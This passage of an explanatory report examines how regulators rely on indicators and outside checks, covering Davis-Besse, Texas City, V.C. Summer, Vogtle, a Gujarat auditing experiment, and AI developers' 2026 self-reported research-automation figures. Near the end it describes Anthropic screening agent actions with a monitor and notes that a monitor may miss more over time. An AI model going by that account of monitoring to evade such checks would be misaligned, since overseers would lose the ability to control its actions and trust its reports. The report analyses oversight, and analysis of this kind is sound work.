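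The NRC had one more chance in 2001, when another plant found dangerous cracks in the same kind of tube. It asked the most vulnerable plants to inspect their tubes by the end of the year, but FirstEnergy wanted to wait until its planned shutdown at the end of March 2002. NRC staff concluded that Davis-Besse satisfied only one of five safety principles, and they drafted an order to shut it down. But officials believed they needed direct proof of a leak, which they could get only by shutting the plant down to look, so uncertainty favoured continued operation, as it had with Starliner's thrusters. They settled on a mid-February shutdown.

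The indicator would have missed the leak at Davis-Besse even if the leakage figures had been reported honestly. GAO did not find that anyone had manipulated them, so the case is not mainly an example of Goodhart's law. FirstEnergy did put production ahead of safety in other ways. For over a decade it postponed a modification that would have made the lid easier to inspect, mainly because of the cost. In 2000 it recorded that workers had cleaned the lid when they had not finished the job.

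### Texas City: few injuries and many leaks

On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, were restarting a tall tower that separated flammable liquids. They pumped liquid in for over three hours without letting any out, while a faulty gauge showed the level falling. The tower overflowed into a disposal system, and liquid shot out of a vent stack and formed a vapour cloud, which exploded. The blast killed 15 people in or near office trailers and injured 180, according to the US Chemical Safety Board's investigation report, *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007).

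The refinery's injury rate, the usual measure of safety, was a third of the industry average. But most workplace injuries come from falls and other simple accidents, which have little to do with whether a tower overflows. The rate also excluded deaths, including those of three workers at the site in 2004.

| Indicator | What happened before the explosion | In the 2003–2004 bonus formula? |
|---|---|---|
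| Recordable injuries | A third of the industry average | Yes |
| Deaths | Three in 2004 | No |
| Leaks and other releases | Rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004 | No |
| Process safety actions completed | Fell from 95 percent in 2002 to 79 percent in 2004 | No, BP had removed it in 2003 |

The injury rate was the only safety measure in the bonus plan. Safety made up 10 percent of the bonus, and cutting costs made up 50 percent. The actions in the last row were repairs and other steps to prevent fires, explosions and chemical releases. The manager responsible for them said the completion rate had fallen since BP dropped it from the bonus formula.

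This suggests that the bonus had got some work done, which is a reason to reward people for maintaining safeguards as well as for avoiding injuries. But some of the 95 percent may have been paperwork. Consultants who surveyed the staff in late 2004 found that people tended to tick boxes and then forget about the risk. Workers told them that managers were "too worried about seat belts" and not worried enough about catastrophic accidents.

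Many managers knew that the refinery was dangerous. Its safety plan of 15 March 2005 warned that the site would probably kill someone in the next 12 to 18 months. Two days later, the head of the refinery told supervisors that its safety performance so far that year "may be the best ever". BP's refining executives had considered intervening further, but CSB found that they held back because injury rates had improved.

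The refinery's computer records showed that the liquid had risen above the range of the gauge in more than three-quarters of the tower's start-ups over the previous five years. Operators did not report this warning sign, and managers did not review the records. The refinery planned to track how often its equipment exceeded safe limits, but had not yet started.

The federal workplace safety agency, OSHA, also relied on injury rates to decide where to send inspectors. After an explosion killed 23 people at another Texas plant in 1989, OSHA promised to take the risk of catastrophe into account, and it then developed a comprehensive inspection for chemical hazards. But from 1995 until the BP explosion, federal inspectors carried out only nine planned inspections of this type, none at an oil refinery. After the explosion, OSHA found 301 wilful violations at Texas City and fined BP $21 million.

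### Inspectors miss hazards too

Traditional inspections did not prevent either accident, which is a fair point in defence of performance-based oversight. The NRC approved Davis-Besse's corrosion programme in 1990. It found a violation in 1999, after acid had corroded some bolts, but accepted the company's plan for improvements and never checked whether the company had finished them. Its rules for inspecting reactor lids did not require plants to remove the insulation, so they could comply without looking at every tube. In 1992 OSHA issued a citation for an unsafe vent stack at Texas City, similar to the one that later failed, but withdrew the citation in a settlement.

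These are serious failures, but an agency can correct most of them by training its inspectors and following up on what they find. The green rating gave no sign of the corrosion, but an inspector who knew what rust on the lid meant could have discovered it in 2000.

Detailed rules can also work well against a hazard that officials already suspect. France was worried about cracks in the same alloy, so it made its plants remove the insulation and examine the tubes thoroughly at every refuelling. Any sign of cracking meant more frequent examinations, which were so expensive that the plants replaced their lids instead. The NRC had known about such cracks for years but considered them a minor risk.

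The French approach covers only hazards that somebody has already thought of. For others, an agency has to rely on indicators and on inspectors who are free to follow up anything odd. The leakage figures at Davis-Besse would have been useful if a lasting rise had triggered an inspection, even while leakage was well within the limit.

GAO recommended that the NRC develop a way to spot early signs that a plant's safety was getting worse. The NRC resisted, saying that collecting this information would mean getting involved in managing the plants, and it stressed that it had to rely heavily on their owners for complete and accurate information. GAO answered that analysing data for changes is different from telling a company how to run its plant. GAO had the better argument, at least about leakage, because the NRC already had the figures.

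### What regulators changed

An NRC task force concluded that the corrosion at Davis-Besse was preventable, according to *Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, a government summary of the case. Senior managers endorsed all but two of the task force's 51 recommendations (NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force* lists the steps). The NRC required more thorough examinations of reactor lids and gave its inspectors more training on corrosion. It let Davis-Besse restart in March 2004 on the condition that outsiders assess the plant's safety culture every year for five years. GAO expected these changes to prevent another corroded lid but not necessarily a different kind of accident.

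After the Texas City refinery explosion, a panel that BP funded at CSB's urging found "material deficiencies" in safety at all five of BP's US refineries, according to CSB's *U.S. Chemical Safety Board Concludes Organizational and Safety Deficiencies at All Levels*. CSB called on BP to adopt new safety indicators. Safety+Health's *Chemical Safety Board marks 20th anniversary of Texas City refinery explosion* quotes an anniversary report in which CSB counted developing and tracking such indicators among the industry's significant advances, along with safer locations for trailers. CSB was partly assessing the effect of its own recommendations, and more tracking does not by itself show that explosions have become less likely.

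On 25 March 2026 the NRC voted for changes to its reactor inspections. Together with changes from 2025 and security changes still proposed, these would cut routine inspection hours by 38 percent, from 2,012 a year to about 1,250 at a typical site with two reactors. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* gives its reasons. The NRC will keep at least two resident inspectors at every plant.

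The case for the cut rests largely on indicators. King (2026), in *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program*, reported three improvements since the colour ratings began in 2000:

- Events or faults that could have led towards an accident fell by about 60 percent.
- Emergency reactor shutdowns have roughly halved, despite a slight rise in the latest years.
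- Findings and indicators worse than green have averaged about 70 percent fewer a year since 2015 than before.

Counts of smaller events that could lead to a meltdown are better evidence of safety than the absence of a meltdown. The United States has run roughly 100 reactors for the 25 years since 2000, or about 2,500 reactor-years, without a meltdown. By the 3/n rule, that record alone cannot exclude a rate of one meltdown per 830 reactor-years, or about one every nine years across today's fleet. Engineers have good reasons to think the true rate is much lower, but they need other evidence to show it, and these counts provide some.

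The last of King's three measures is weaker, because inspectors produce many of the findings. If they spend fewer hours inspecting, they will probably find less, and the plants will appear to have improved. King also acknowledged that some of the past decline came from changes to the thresholds for security findings. The NRC is now also raising the threshold for recording minor problems, although plants must still correct every violation. At least one staff member formally objected to the new screening process, in a document the NRC has not published. A similar restriction in 2000 kept the signs of corrosion at Davis-Besse out of inspection reports.

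The evidence comparing performance-based oversight with prescriptive inspection is thin, partly because catastrophes are too rare to compare their rates under each system. OSHA came close to a direct test in 1985 and 1986, when it tried a broader method in 40 inspections of chemical plants. It concluded that checking compliance with its standards was not enough to find potential catastrophes, and that inspectors should also examine a plant's physical condition and how its managers controlled hazards. However, the agency was reviewing its own programme and had no count of disasters avoided. OSHA's later record also shows that a better method achieves little if the agency hardly ever uses it.

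The NRC could now collect better evidence fairly cheaply by keeping the old inspection hours at a few randomly chosen plants and checking whether the extra hours turn up problems that the indicators missed.

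## Independent checks and penalties for false reports

Extra inspections can help the NRC because its inspectors do not work for the power plants. Many other checks come from consultants or auditors hired by the company, who may lose the next contract if they report unwelcome findings. An agency that relies on such a check needs to know how independent the check is, and what the company and its auditor would lose by lying.

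### Four tests of independence

A check can be independent in some ways and not in others, so it helps to ask four questions:

- **Who appoints the checker?** A company that picks its own auditor can shop around for a lenient one.
- **Who pays?** An auditor who relies on the company for fees has a reason to please it, even if someone else made the appointment.
- **Who chooses the evidence?** An honest auditor who sees only the samples the company selected can truthfully report that they look fine.
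- **Who may publish?** If the company controls the report, the government may never see it.

These questions apply equally to people who audit AI models. A later section covers those auditors' funding and access. The question about publication mattered most in South Carolina.

### V.C. Summer: a warning the regulator never saw

In 2008, utilities in South Carolina and Georgia each arranged to build two nuclear reactors of the same design, the Westinghouse AP1000. The South Carolina pair, at the V.C. Summer site, was expected to cost about $9.8 billion. The power company SCANA owned 55 percent of the project and ran it, and the state-owned utility Santee Cooper owned the rest.

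Most of what outsiders know about SCANA's private views comes from *Complaint* (2020), in which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces US securities law, accused the company of fraud. The complaint contains only the SEC's allegations, but the two SCANA executives it named later pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit fraud.

By 2015 SCANA's nuclear project was years late, and Westinghouse was promising to finish the two reactors in June 2019 and June 2020. SCANA needed them finished by 1 January 2021 to qualify for $1.4 billion in federal tax credits. In April its own nuclear team wrote that Westinghouse "has no credibility for developing a realistic schedule". Two days later Stephen Byrne, who oversaw SCANA's nuclear operations, gave the Westinghouse dates to financial analysts. In May he told South Carolina's Public Service Commission, which set SCANA's electricity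 rates, that those dates were the best forecast available.

SCANA also hired the engineering firm Bechtel to assess the project. In October 2015 Bechtel told the executives that, at best, one reactor would be ready between December 2020 and August 2021, and the other between June 2022 and June 2023. That month SCANA announced a new agreement with Westinghouse that moved the official dates by only 60 days. Less than a month after hearing Bechtel's findings, the executives contradicted them in testimony to the commission.

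Bechtel's written report, dated February 2016, described flawed construction plans, faulty designs and inadequate management. The SEC alleged that Kevin Marsh, SCANA's chief executive, tried to delay the report and then told Bechtel to send it to the company's attorney, according to the Lexington Chronicle's *SCANA execs hid facts, leading to federal charges*. The owners stopped construction in July 2017, after spending about $9 billion on reactors that were less than half built. The governor published the report that September over the objections of Santee Cooper's lawyers, according to World Nuclear News' *US governor releases report on VC Summer flaws*.

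Bechtel had a reason to please its client and gave it bad news anyway. But SCANA had ordered the report and could keep it from the commission. The state's Office of Regulatory Staff also reported on the project, but it had to both represent the public and advance the interests of utilities.

Bob Guild, a lawyer for the Sierra Club, said that a capable commission could have used the report to stop the project two years earlier. But he thought the existing commission would probably have approved SCANA's rate increases even if the report had been published, according to an article carried by SCSBC. In the same article, Marsh denied hiding important information and said the regulatory staff knew about some of the problems.

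### Vogtle: warnings the regulator heard

Georgia's regulator received the warnings that South Carolina's did not. Georgia Power and its partners were building two reactors at Plant Vogtle, originally expected to cost about $10 billion. *Direct Testimony of Steven D. Roetger, William R. Jacobs, Jr., Ph.D* shows that Jacobs had been helping the Georgia Public Service Commission monitor construction since August 2009. In 2018 the commission's staff also brought in the Vogtle Monitoring Group, which kept an electrical construction specialist on site full time, according to *Direct Testimony of Don Grace*. The monitors testified at the commission's regular hearings on the project.

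Westinghouse had agreed to build the reactors for a largely fixed price, but it went bankrupt in March 2017. Southern Nuclear, a sister company of Georgia Power, took over. In January 2018 the commission let construction continue, on the understanding that it would cost a total of $17.1 billion and finish in November 2022.

That June, the monitoring group gave its own assessment of the dates. The figures in the table come from its final report, the Georgia Public Service Commission's *Reasonableness and Prudence Report* (2023), except for the second reactor's actual date, which came after the report.

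| | Date the commission approved | Monitors' estimate in June 2018 | The same with time for surprises | Actual start of commercial operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First new reactor | November 2021 | August–December 2022 | About March 2023 | July 2023 |
| Second new reactor | November 2022 | August–December 2023 | About March 2024 | April 2024 |

The monitors added at least some of the allowance for surprises in a later note, so hindsight may have improved the fourth column. But their warning was public at the time. In December 2018, *PSC staff concerned more project delays ahead for Vogtle nuclear plant* (Ondieki, 2018) reported that the commission's staff and independent analysts feared Georgia Power would miss its new dates.

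The monitors did worse on cost. In June 2018 they thought $17.1 billion was achievable, but the project cost about $21 billion before financing, more than twice the original estimate. They blamed the difference on later mismanagement. For example, Southern Nuclear counted work as complete before inspecting it, and the inspections then found wiring that workers had to redo. Fuel is usually loaded six months after a major round of testing begins, but for the first reactor it took 18 months. One monitor estimated that the backlog of inspection records alone added about $500 million, The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported. Georgia Power's progress figures were also misleading. In April 2019 it reported that the project was 77 percent complete, when the monitors calculated 58 percent from the project's costs.

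Independent monitoring did not keep Georgia Power's forecasts realistic. In 2020 the Georgia Public Service Commission's staff testified that the company had "grossly under-estimated" the cost of Vogtle Units 3 and 4 in its filings for ten years, according to the Southern Alliance for Clean Energy's *Vogtle Units 3 & 4 (VCM 23)* (2020).

#### Why the commission kept going

At many of the reviews, the case for continuing rested on comparing the cost of finishing the reactors with the full cost of a new gas plant. This is the right comparison because the money already spent could not be recovered. But it requires a good estimate of the remaining cost, and a company that always underestimates that cost can make almost any half-built project look worth finishing. In April 2019 the company estimated the remaining cost at $7.2 billion, and the monitors later put the cost of the same work at about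 $11.2 billion. If the alternative had cost $9 billion (an invented figure), the commission would have continued the project based on the company's estimate and stopped it based on the monitors' estimate.

Tom Newsome, a witness for the commission's staff, later testified that overruns and delays had "completely eliminated any benefit on a life cycle cost basis", according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution. Georgia Power disagreed and told Capitol Beat that the reactors were economical and would supply emissions-free power for 60 to 80 years.

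The monitors did help the state decide who should pay. The commission can make customers pay only for costs it finds reasonable and prudent. In August 2023, its staff and Georgia Power agreed to cap customers' share of the construction costs at $7.562 billion, according to Albany CEO's *PSC’s Public Interest Advocacy Staff & Georgia Power Reach Agreement on Vogtle* (2023). The cap was only $262 million above the company's 2018 figure, and most of the increase was for pandemic costs. Georgia Power owned 45.7 percent of the project, so a proportionate share of the $4 billion overrun would have been about $1.8 billion.

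The monitors had years of dated testimony and were ready to use it against any larger claim. They probably helped save customers more than a billion dollars, though the company might have settled for a similar amount without them. Because of the settlement, the commission also did not have to rule on which of the company's decisions had been imprudent.

Georgia's customers got two working reactors at double the price, while South Carolina's paid over $1 billion in higher rates for none. The monitors should not get most of the credit for that difference, because Vogtle's owners also chose to continue after the bankruptcy. Monitoring gave Georgia's commission a good forecast of the delay and a strong position in negotiations. But it could not make the electricians follow the wiring standard or make the commission act on what the monitors reported, just as good cost data could not save the A-12.

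### The Gujarat experiment

A randomised experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat comes much closer to isolating the effect of independence than two reactor projects can. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to change how auditors checked 473 industrial plants (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

Since 1996, plants with high pollution potential had been required to hire auditors to measure their emissions three times a year. An audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify auditors who filed inaccurate reports. But plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although a proper one at a typical textile plant would cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

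The researchers randomly put about half of the plants under a new system for two years.

| | Usual system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who pays | The plant, at a negotiated price | A central fund, at a fixed 45,000 rupees in the first year |
| Who chooses the evidence | The auditor, on dates arranged in advance | The same, but independent engineers repeat a random 20 percent of readings unannounced |
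| Who gets the report | The plant and the regulator | The plant and the regulator |

The repeated readings were back-checks, second measurements made on a sample to test whether the first inspector reported truthfully. In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to accuracy, paying the most accurate half of the auditors 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the experiment, the researchers also back-checked some plants under the usual system, without warning the auditors. For airborne particles, the auditors had reported 7 percent of these plants as over the legal limit, but the back-checks found 59 percent over it. The auditors had reported 73 percent of the plants as just under the limit (75 to 100 percent of it), but the back-checks found 19 percent in that range.

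Across all pollutants, auditors under the usual system falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as within the limit. The new system cut these false reports by about 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from using firms that were more honest.

Pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations on average. That estimate shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 if the most extreme readings from a few very dirty plants in the comparison group are given less weight. Nearly all of the improvement was in water pollution, and the share of readings within legal limits hardly changed.

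The regulator's penalties help explain this pattern. When its own inspectors found a reading up to one and a half times the limit, it threatened to close the plant or cut off its power less than 10 percent of the time. For readings over ten times the limit, it did so more than 70 percent of the time. The plants that cut their pollution were the dirtiest ones, which were the most likely to face these threats if an auditor reported honestly.

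Duflo and colleagues tested the changes as a package, so they could not say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when bonuses for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonuses helped, but the researchers did not randomise the timing. They also warned that the effects might fade over a longer period if back-checkers began to collude with auditors. Back-checks require something that a second person can measure again, such as smoke. They are harder to apply to an estimate of when a reactor will be finished, because two honest experts might disagree.

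### When a false report pays

A simple condition captures how checks and penalties work together. Let G be what a company gains by filing a false report instead of a true one, p the chance that someone detects it, and L the company's loss if they do, including anything it has to pay back. On average, lying is worth G − pL to the company. A false report therefore does not pay when

G < p × L.

Suppose a company could gain $10 million by hiding a delay. The table shows three ways to make this unprofitable.

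| | Gain (G) | Chance of detection (p) | Loss if detected (L) | Expected loss (p × L) | Does lying pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $10 million | 10% | $50 million | $5 million | Yes |
| More checks | $10 million | 25% | $50 million | $12.5 million | No |
| Heavier penalty | $10 million | 10% | $150 million | $15 million | No |
| Less to gain | $4 million | 10% | $50 million | $5 million | No |

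Governments often prefer heavier penalties because they cost less than inspectors. But a company worth $60 million cannot lose $150 million, so its owners may treat any larger fine as if it were $60 million. In this example, the expected loss would be only $6 million, and lying would still be profitable. To deter a small company with a lot to gain, the agency has to raise the chance of detection.

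Back-checks are a cheap way to catch false reporting when a company reports often. If an agency back-checks a random 20 percent of reports and recognises every false one it checks, its chance of catching at least one of n false reports is 1 − 0.8ⁿ, which is 20 percent for one false report, 49 percent for three and 89 percent for ten.

#### Applying the condition to SCANA

The SEC's *Energy Companies Agree to Settle Fraud Charges* (2020) announced a proposed settlement in which SCANA would pay a $25 million penalty, and SCANA and its subsidiary would give up $112.5 million plus interest. Before interest, these payments total less than 14 percent of the $1 billion or more they collected in higher rates. The higher rates helped finance construction, and SCANA's investors lost hundreds of millions of dollars when the truth came out, so the $1 billion was not pure gain. If it had been, these payments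 would not have deterred the fraud even if detection had been certain.

The executives who made the decisions also had their own gains and losses. Marsh and Byrne each received millions in bonuses, which depended partly on their oversight of the project. A fine that the company pays may cost an executive very little, whereas prison is hard to pass on to shareholders. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Fourth and Final V.C. Summer Executive Sentenced for Misconduct* lists the sentences:

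- Marsh received two years in prison and a $5 million penalty.
- Byrne received 15 months in prison and had to pay over $1 million.
- Jeffrey Benjamin, a Westinghouse executive, received a year and a day in prison and a $100,000 fine for causing SCANA to keep false records.
- Carl Churchman, who directed the project for Westinghouse, received six months of home detention for lying to federal investigators.

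The judge said she gave Benjamin a longer sentence so that other executives would not expect to get out of similar trouble by writing a check, News From The States reported.

The condition assumes that people weigh costs and benefits, but they do not always do so. A prosecutor told the court that Byrne's failing seemed to be pride and not greed: "I genuinely believe as an engineer he wanted to build this thing" (SCETV). Someone who badly wants a project to succeed may expect it to recover before anyone notices the lie. The threat of prison deters such a person only if they think they are likely to be caught, so visible checks may deter them more than a longer sentence would.

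### Laws that raise the loss or the chance of detection

American law raises both sides of p × L, but each of the main laws covers only some false reports.

The False Claims Act applies to anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for payment to the federal government. The offender owes three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth, so managers can't escape liability by avoiding the facts. The act also lets private people, often employees, sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money, usually between 15 and 30 percent. These provisions make the act powerful for federal contracts, including those with milestone payments. It is much less useful to regulators or outside observers who pay the company nothing, or in cases like SCANA's, where customers rather than the federal government paid for the false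 forecasts.

The false-statements statute fills part of that gap. Anyone who knowingly and willfully makes a materially false statement in a matter under federal jurisdiction commits a crime punishable by up to five years in prison, even if the statement wasn't under oath and no money changed hands. But prosecutors must show that the person knew the statement was false, which is difficult with forecasts. A manager who says a reactor will be ready in June can usually claim to have believed it, unless someone finds a memo like the one from SCANA's nuclear team. The statute also doesn't generally cover statements to a state commission. Marsh and Byrne pleaded guilty instead to conspiracy to commit mail and wire fraud.

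Securities law applied to SCANA because the company had misled investors as well as regulators. An SEC official said that public companies and their senior executives must "speak truthfully in their statements to investors", according to Columbia Business Report (2020). But securities law protects investors, so it helps with safety only when a hidden hazard would matter to someone buying the company's shares or bonds.

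The SEC also rewards whistleblowers, who can receive 10 to 30 percent of what it collects in cases worth more than $1 million. Rewards mainly raise the chance of detection. If ten employees know about a false report and each independently has a 3 percent chance of telling the government, the chance that at least one does is 26 percent. If a reward doubles each person's chance to 6 percent, the chance of at least one report rises to 46 percent.

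Colleagues do not decide independently whether to report a problem, because each can take the others' silence as a sign that nothing is wrong, as may have happened with Boeing's simulator test. Rewards also depend on someone having broken the law, so an engineer who reports a real danger that no rule covers will usually receive no reward and may still annoy their manager.

### Do heavy penalties make companies hide more?

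The main objection to heavy penalties is that they can make companies disclose less. A company that might face a ruinous fine for an incorrect report will have its lawyers remove everything it is not obliged to disclose. It may also avoid running tests whose results it would have to report, as Kolt and colleagues warned about AI developers. Even if a company is honest and careful, a 2 percent chance per report of a mistaken conviction that would lose it $150 million gives each report an expected cost of $3 million, so it would be sensible for the company to report as little as possible.

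Aviation has a good partial answer. It protects people who admit mistakes and keeps the penalties for those who lie. Since 1976 NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System for the FAA. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others send confidential reports of mistakes and hazards to NASA, which has no power to punish them and removes their names before sharing what it learns. If the FAA discovers an unintentional violation in some other way, a pilot who reported it to NASA within ten days can normally avoid a fine or suspension. The protection does not cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations.

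The deterrence condition helps explain why this can work, since part of the gain from lying is avoiding punishment for the truth. In the last row of the earlier table, the company's gain was only $4 million. Telling the truth might previously have cost it $10 million, with a $6 million fine for the delay and $4 million in extra work. If the agency waives the fine for companies that report a delay promptly, the gain from lying falls to $4 million, below the expected loss of $5 million. The company is then better off reporting the delay, even though the agency has neither hired an inspector nor raised the penalty for lying.

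Protected reporting is hard to evaluate because nobody can count the mistakes that people still don't report. A scheme designed for individual pilots and mechanics also may not suit a company's decisions about its products. A company could abuse a broad amnesty by reporting a hazard without fixing it, so the protection should require a fix.

Protection from punishment also cannot help much when admitting the truth would itself cost a company money. South Carolina's commission could have promised never to punish SCANA for admitting that the reactors were late, but the company would still have expected to lose its tax credits. In such cases, an agency needs its own copy of the outside assessment.

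## What AI developers report about their own progress and safety

Most public information about frontier AI models comes from the companies that build them, and few independent assessments exist to compare it with. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published detailed figures on research automation, the use of AI systems to do AI research and development. They also reported whether their models had reached the danger levels in their safety frameworks, in which each company states which capabilities it considers dangerous and how it will respond.

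These claims serve as milestones, so a reader can ask how the company defined each one, who measured it, what evidence is public, and what result would have disproved it. The last question is usually the hardest to answer.

### OpenAI's research intern

In autumn 2025 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, predicted that the company would have AI doing research at the level of an intern by September 2026, and more advanced research by March 2028, The Information reported. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* on 6 September 2026 that it had reached the first goal "according to our measurements". It defined a research intern as a system that "can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some tasks that would take a skilled person several days.

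This definition doesn't specify how reliable the system must be. A system that "can carry out" a task might succeed nearly every time or one time in three. OpenAI also set no limit on how much a human may help. The wording may have become easier to satisfy since March, when the goal was an "autonomous" research intern, according to a summary of Heaven (2026), *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher*. The two descriptions can overlap, because an intern who works alone for three days still takes direction from someone. But FutureSearch, which publishes forecasts about AI, gave only a 43 percent chance that the announcement satisfied a version of the milestone that requires autonomy.

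Much of OpenAI's evidence is about how heavily its researchers use AI agents, models that carry out tasks with some independence. By mid-August, agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. These figures measure effort, like the person-months of labour in Hanford's reports, and a company can put a lot of effort into work that fails.

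The success rates are closer to the claim. OpenAI had an AI classifier judge whether agents completed the tasks that researchers gave them, and success generally rose between January and July. However, the published rates leave out tasks with an uncertain outcome. If 60 out of 100 tasks succeed, 20 fail and 20 are uncertain, the reported success rate would be 75 percent, although the true rate could be as low as 60 percent. OpenAI also disclosed that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention, and a task of a few days is several times longer.

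OpenAI was fairly candid in warning that research would probably speed up by less than the rise in its usage figures, and that researchers were running more experiments partly because they had more computing power. Its claim is also modest enough to be compatible with AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, which reports that leading agents perform poorly on research without a well-defined task. The claim may well be true, but OpenAI chose the tasks, the judge and the standard, so an outsider could hardly show it was false.

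OpenAI's 2028 target, an automated AI researcher, could have the same problem. OpenAI describes this as a system that can work under human supervision to advance deep learning and alignment (making AI systems act as people intend). The company still has time to publish a required success rate and a limit on human interventions before anyone knows whether its system will pass.

### Anthropic's automation index

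On 17 September Anthropic published a prototype index of how much of its AI research and development its model, Claude, does. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI progress. At level AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. At AL5 it works with no human involved, as Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explained.

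Campbell (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that Anthropic rated 26 percent of its research work at AL4 in August, up from less than 1 percent in February, and more than 90 percent at AL3 or above. The company stressed that Claude was "not operating fully autonomously" in any area it measured.

The word "leads" suggests that Claude decides what to research, but under the definition a human still writes the prompt and supervises the work. Ghaffary's Bloomberg article, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, used the slightly stronger word "drives".

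Anthropic based the index on Slack messages and other internal records, and used its own models to make the ratings. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledged that having AI evaluate AI-generated work is risky and that there is no standard method. Small rating errors could change the index a lot because so much of the work is at AL3, just below the AL4 threshold. For example, if the true shares were 19 percent at AL4 and 71 percent at AL3, wrongly rating one in ten AL3 tasks as AL4 would raise the index to 26 percent.

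Such a mistake does not explain the increase as easily, because the same mistake in February would have pushed that month's figure well above 1 percent, unless there was little AL3 work to rate too highly. A change in the records or the rating model could have exaggerated the trend, but Claude's role probably did grow a lot. Outsiders could test this by rating a random sample of the same records, much as the engineers in Gujarat repeated auditors' readings.

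The result also depends on how an index weights different tasks. Fixing a broken experiment and deciding which model to train next are both research tasks, but automating the second would matter much more. Epoch AI divides AI research into more than sixty tasks in six categories and calls the list a first attempt that may omit some.

Anthropic also published safety indicators. In August it screened every action by its research and engineering agents and blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, or at least 21,000, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. If the rate falls next year, the agents may be behaving better or the monitor may be missing more. A second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for automated review, and about 50 a week reach a human. The findings from those human reviews would be better evidence of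 safety than the blocking rate.

Anthropic reported that about 6 percent of its computing power for AI research went to safety work in one week in July. It called this estimate conservative because any work that helped safety and capability equally was counted as capability work. But one week may not be typical, and the figure measures effort rather than results.

### Why productivity is hard to measure from inside

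In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that Claude had written more than 80 percent of the code the company merged into its shared codebase in May. The share had been in the low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic's leaders had previously estimated 90 percent or more, but that figure included scripts and experimental code.

Neither figure shows how much more the company is producing. Suppose its engineers used to write 100 lines a day. If they still write 100 and Claude adds 400, Claude's share is 80 percent and output has grown fivefold. If they now write 20 and Claude writes 80, Claude's share is still 80 percent but output has not grown.

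Anthropic reported that its engineers merged eight times as much code per person in the second quarter of 2026 as in an earlier period, which the essay gives as 2024 in one place and 2021 to 2025 in another. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude as they would without any AI. Anthropic said the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, and it expected the true gain to be somewhat below the poll's median estimate.

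#### Feeling faster

There is good reason to distrust such estimates. In early 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran a trial with 16 open-source software developers, randomly deciding which of their tasks they could use AI for. The developers thought AI had made them about 20 percent faster, but it had made them about 20 percent slower.

The slowdown measured in the first trial is out of date as a guide to today's tools. By 2026 developers preferred working with AI so strongly that METR could not run a proper trial to measure its effect. That preference suggests AI now helps but doesn't prove it, because the developers in the first trial also believed that AI was helping them. The first trial still shows that people who know their work well can misjudge their own speed by 40 percentage points.

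METR then surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the medians for three measures of the value of their work were only 1.4 to 2 times what they would be without it. The gap makes sense because people use AI to do things they would not otherwise have bothered with. A researcher might use it to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, even if the dashboard matters little to the project.

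Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures of value. METR found public work by only two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff reported smaller gains than any other group, possibly because they knew about the earlier trial. Only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed responded, so the sample was far from random.

#### What eight times as much code is worth

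Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to avoid self-reported productivity by working from the amount of merged code. His simplest model is

U = M^β,

where M is the multiple by which code output has grown, β is the share of a researcher's time that went on coding before AI, and U is the resulting multiple of their total output. It assumes that AI does not help with anything except code. With M = 8 and half of the time spent on coding, U is the square root of 8, or about 2.8.

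Kwa found that this estimate barely changes if code is a better or worse substitute for other research work. If AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, the range falls to 2.3 to 2.7. But the estimate is much more sensitive to what counts as code output and how much time researchers used to spend producing it. The table applies the simple formula to four cases.

| Assumption | M | β | U |
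|---|---|---|---|
| New code is as useful per line as old code | 8 | 1/2 | 2.8 |
| Researchers spent only a third of their time coding | 8 | 1/3 | 2.0 |
| AI uses 1.83 times as many lines for the same job | 4.4 | 1/2 | 2.1 |
| AI uses 1.5 times as many lines, and half of the new code is nearly worthless | 2.7 | 1/2 | 1.6 |

The 1.83 figure is a rough central estimate from ten developers in METR's 2025 trial, and the last row is invented. Kwa thinks wordy code explains only part of the increase. Output per person rose from 2.5 times to 8 times its old level within two quarters, when AI was already writing most of the code. He concluded that researchers' output had probably more than doubled, and his central estimate was about 2.5 times.

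Others at METR disagreed with him, and their doubts are reasonable. His model assumes that researchers divide their time to produce as much valuable research as possible, but some may be writing more code because it has become more fun. Anthropic could help settle the dispute by having people compare samples of old and new code without knowing which is which.

### A safety threshold based on speed

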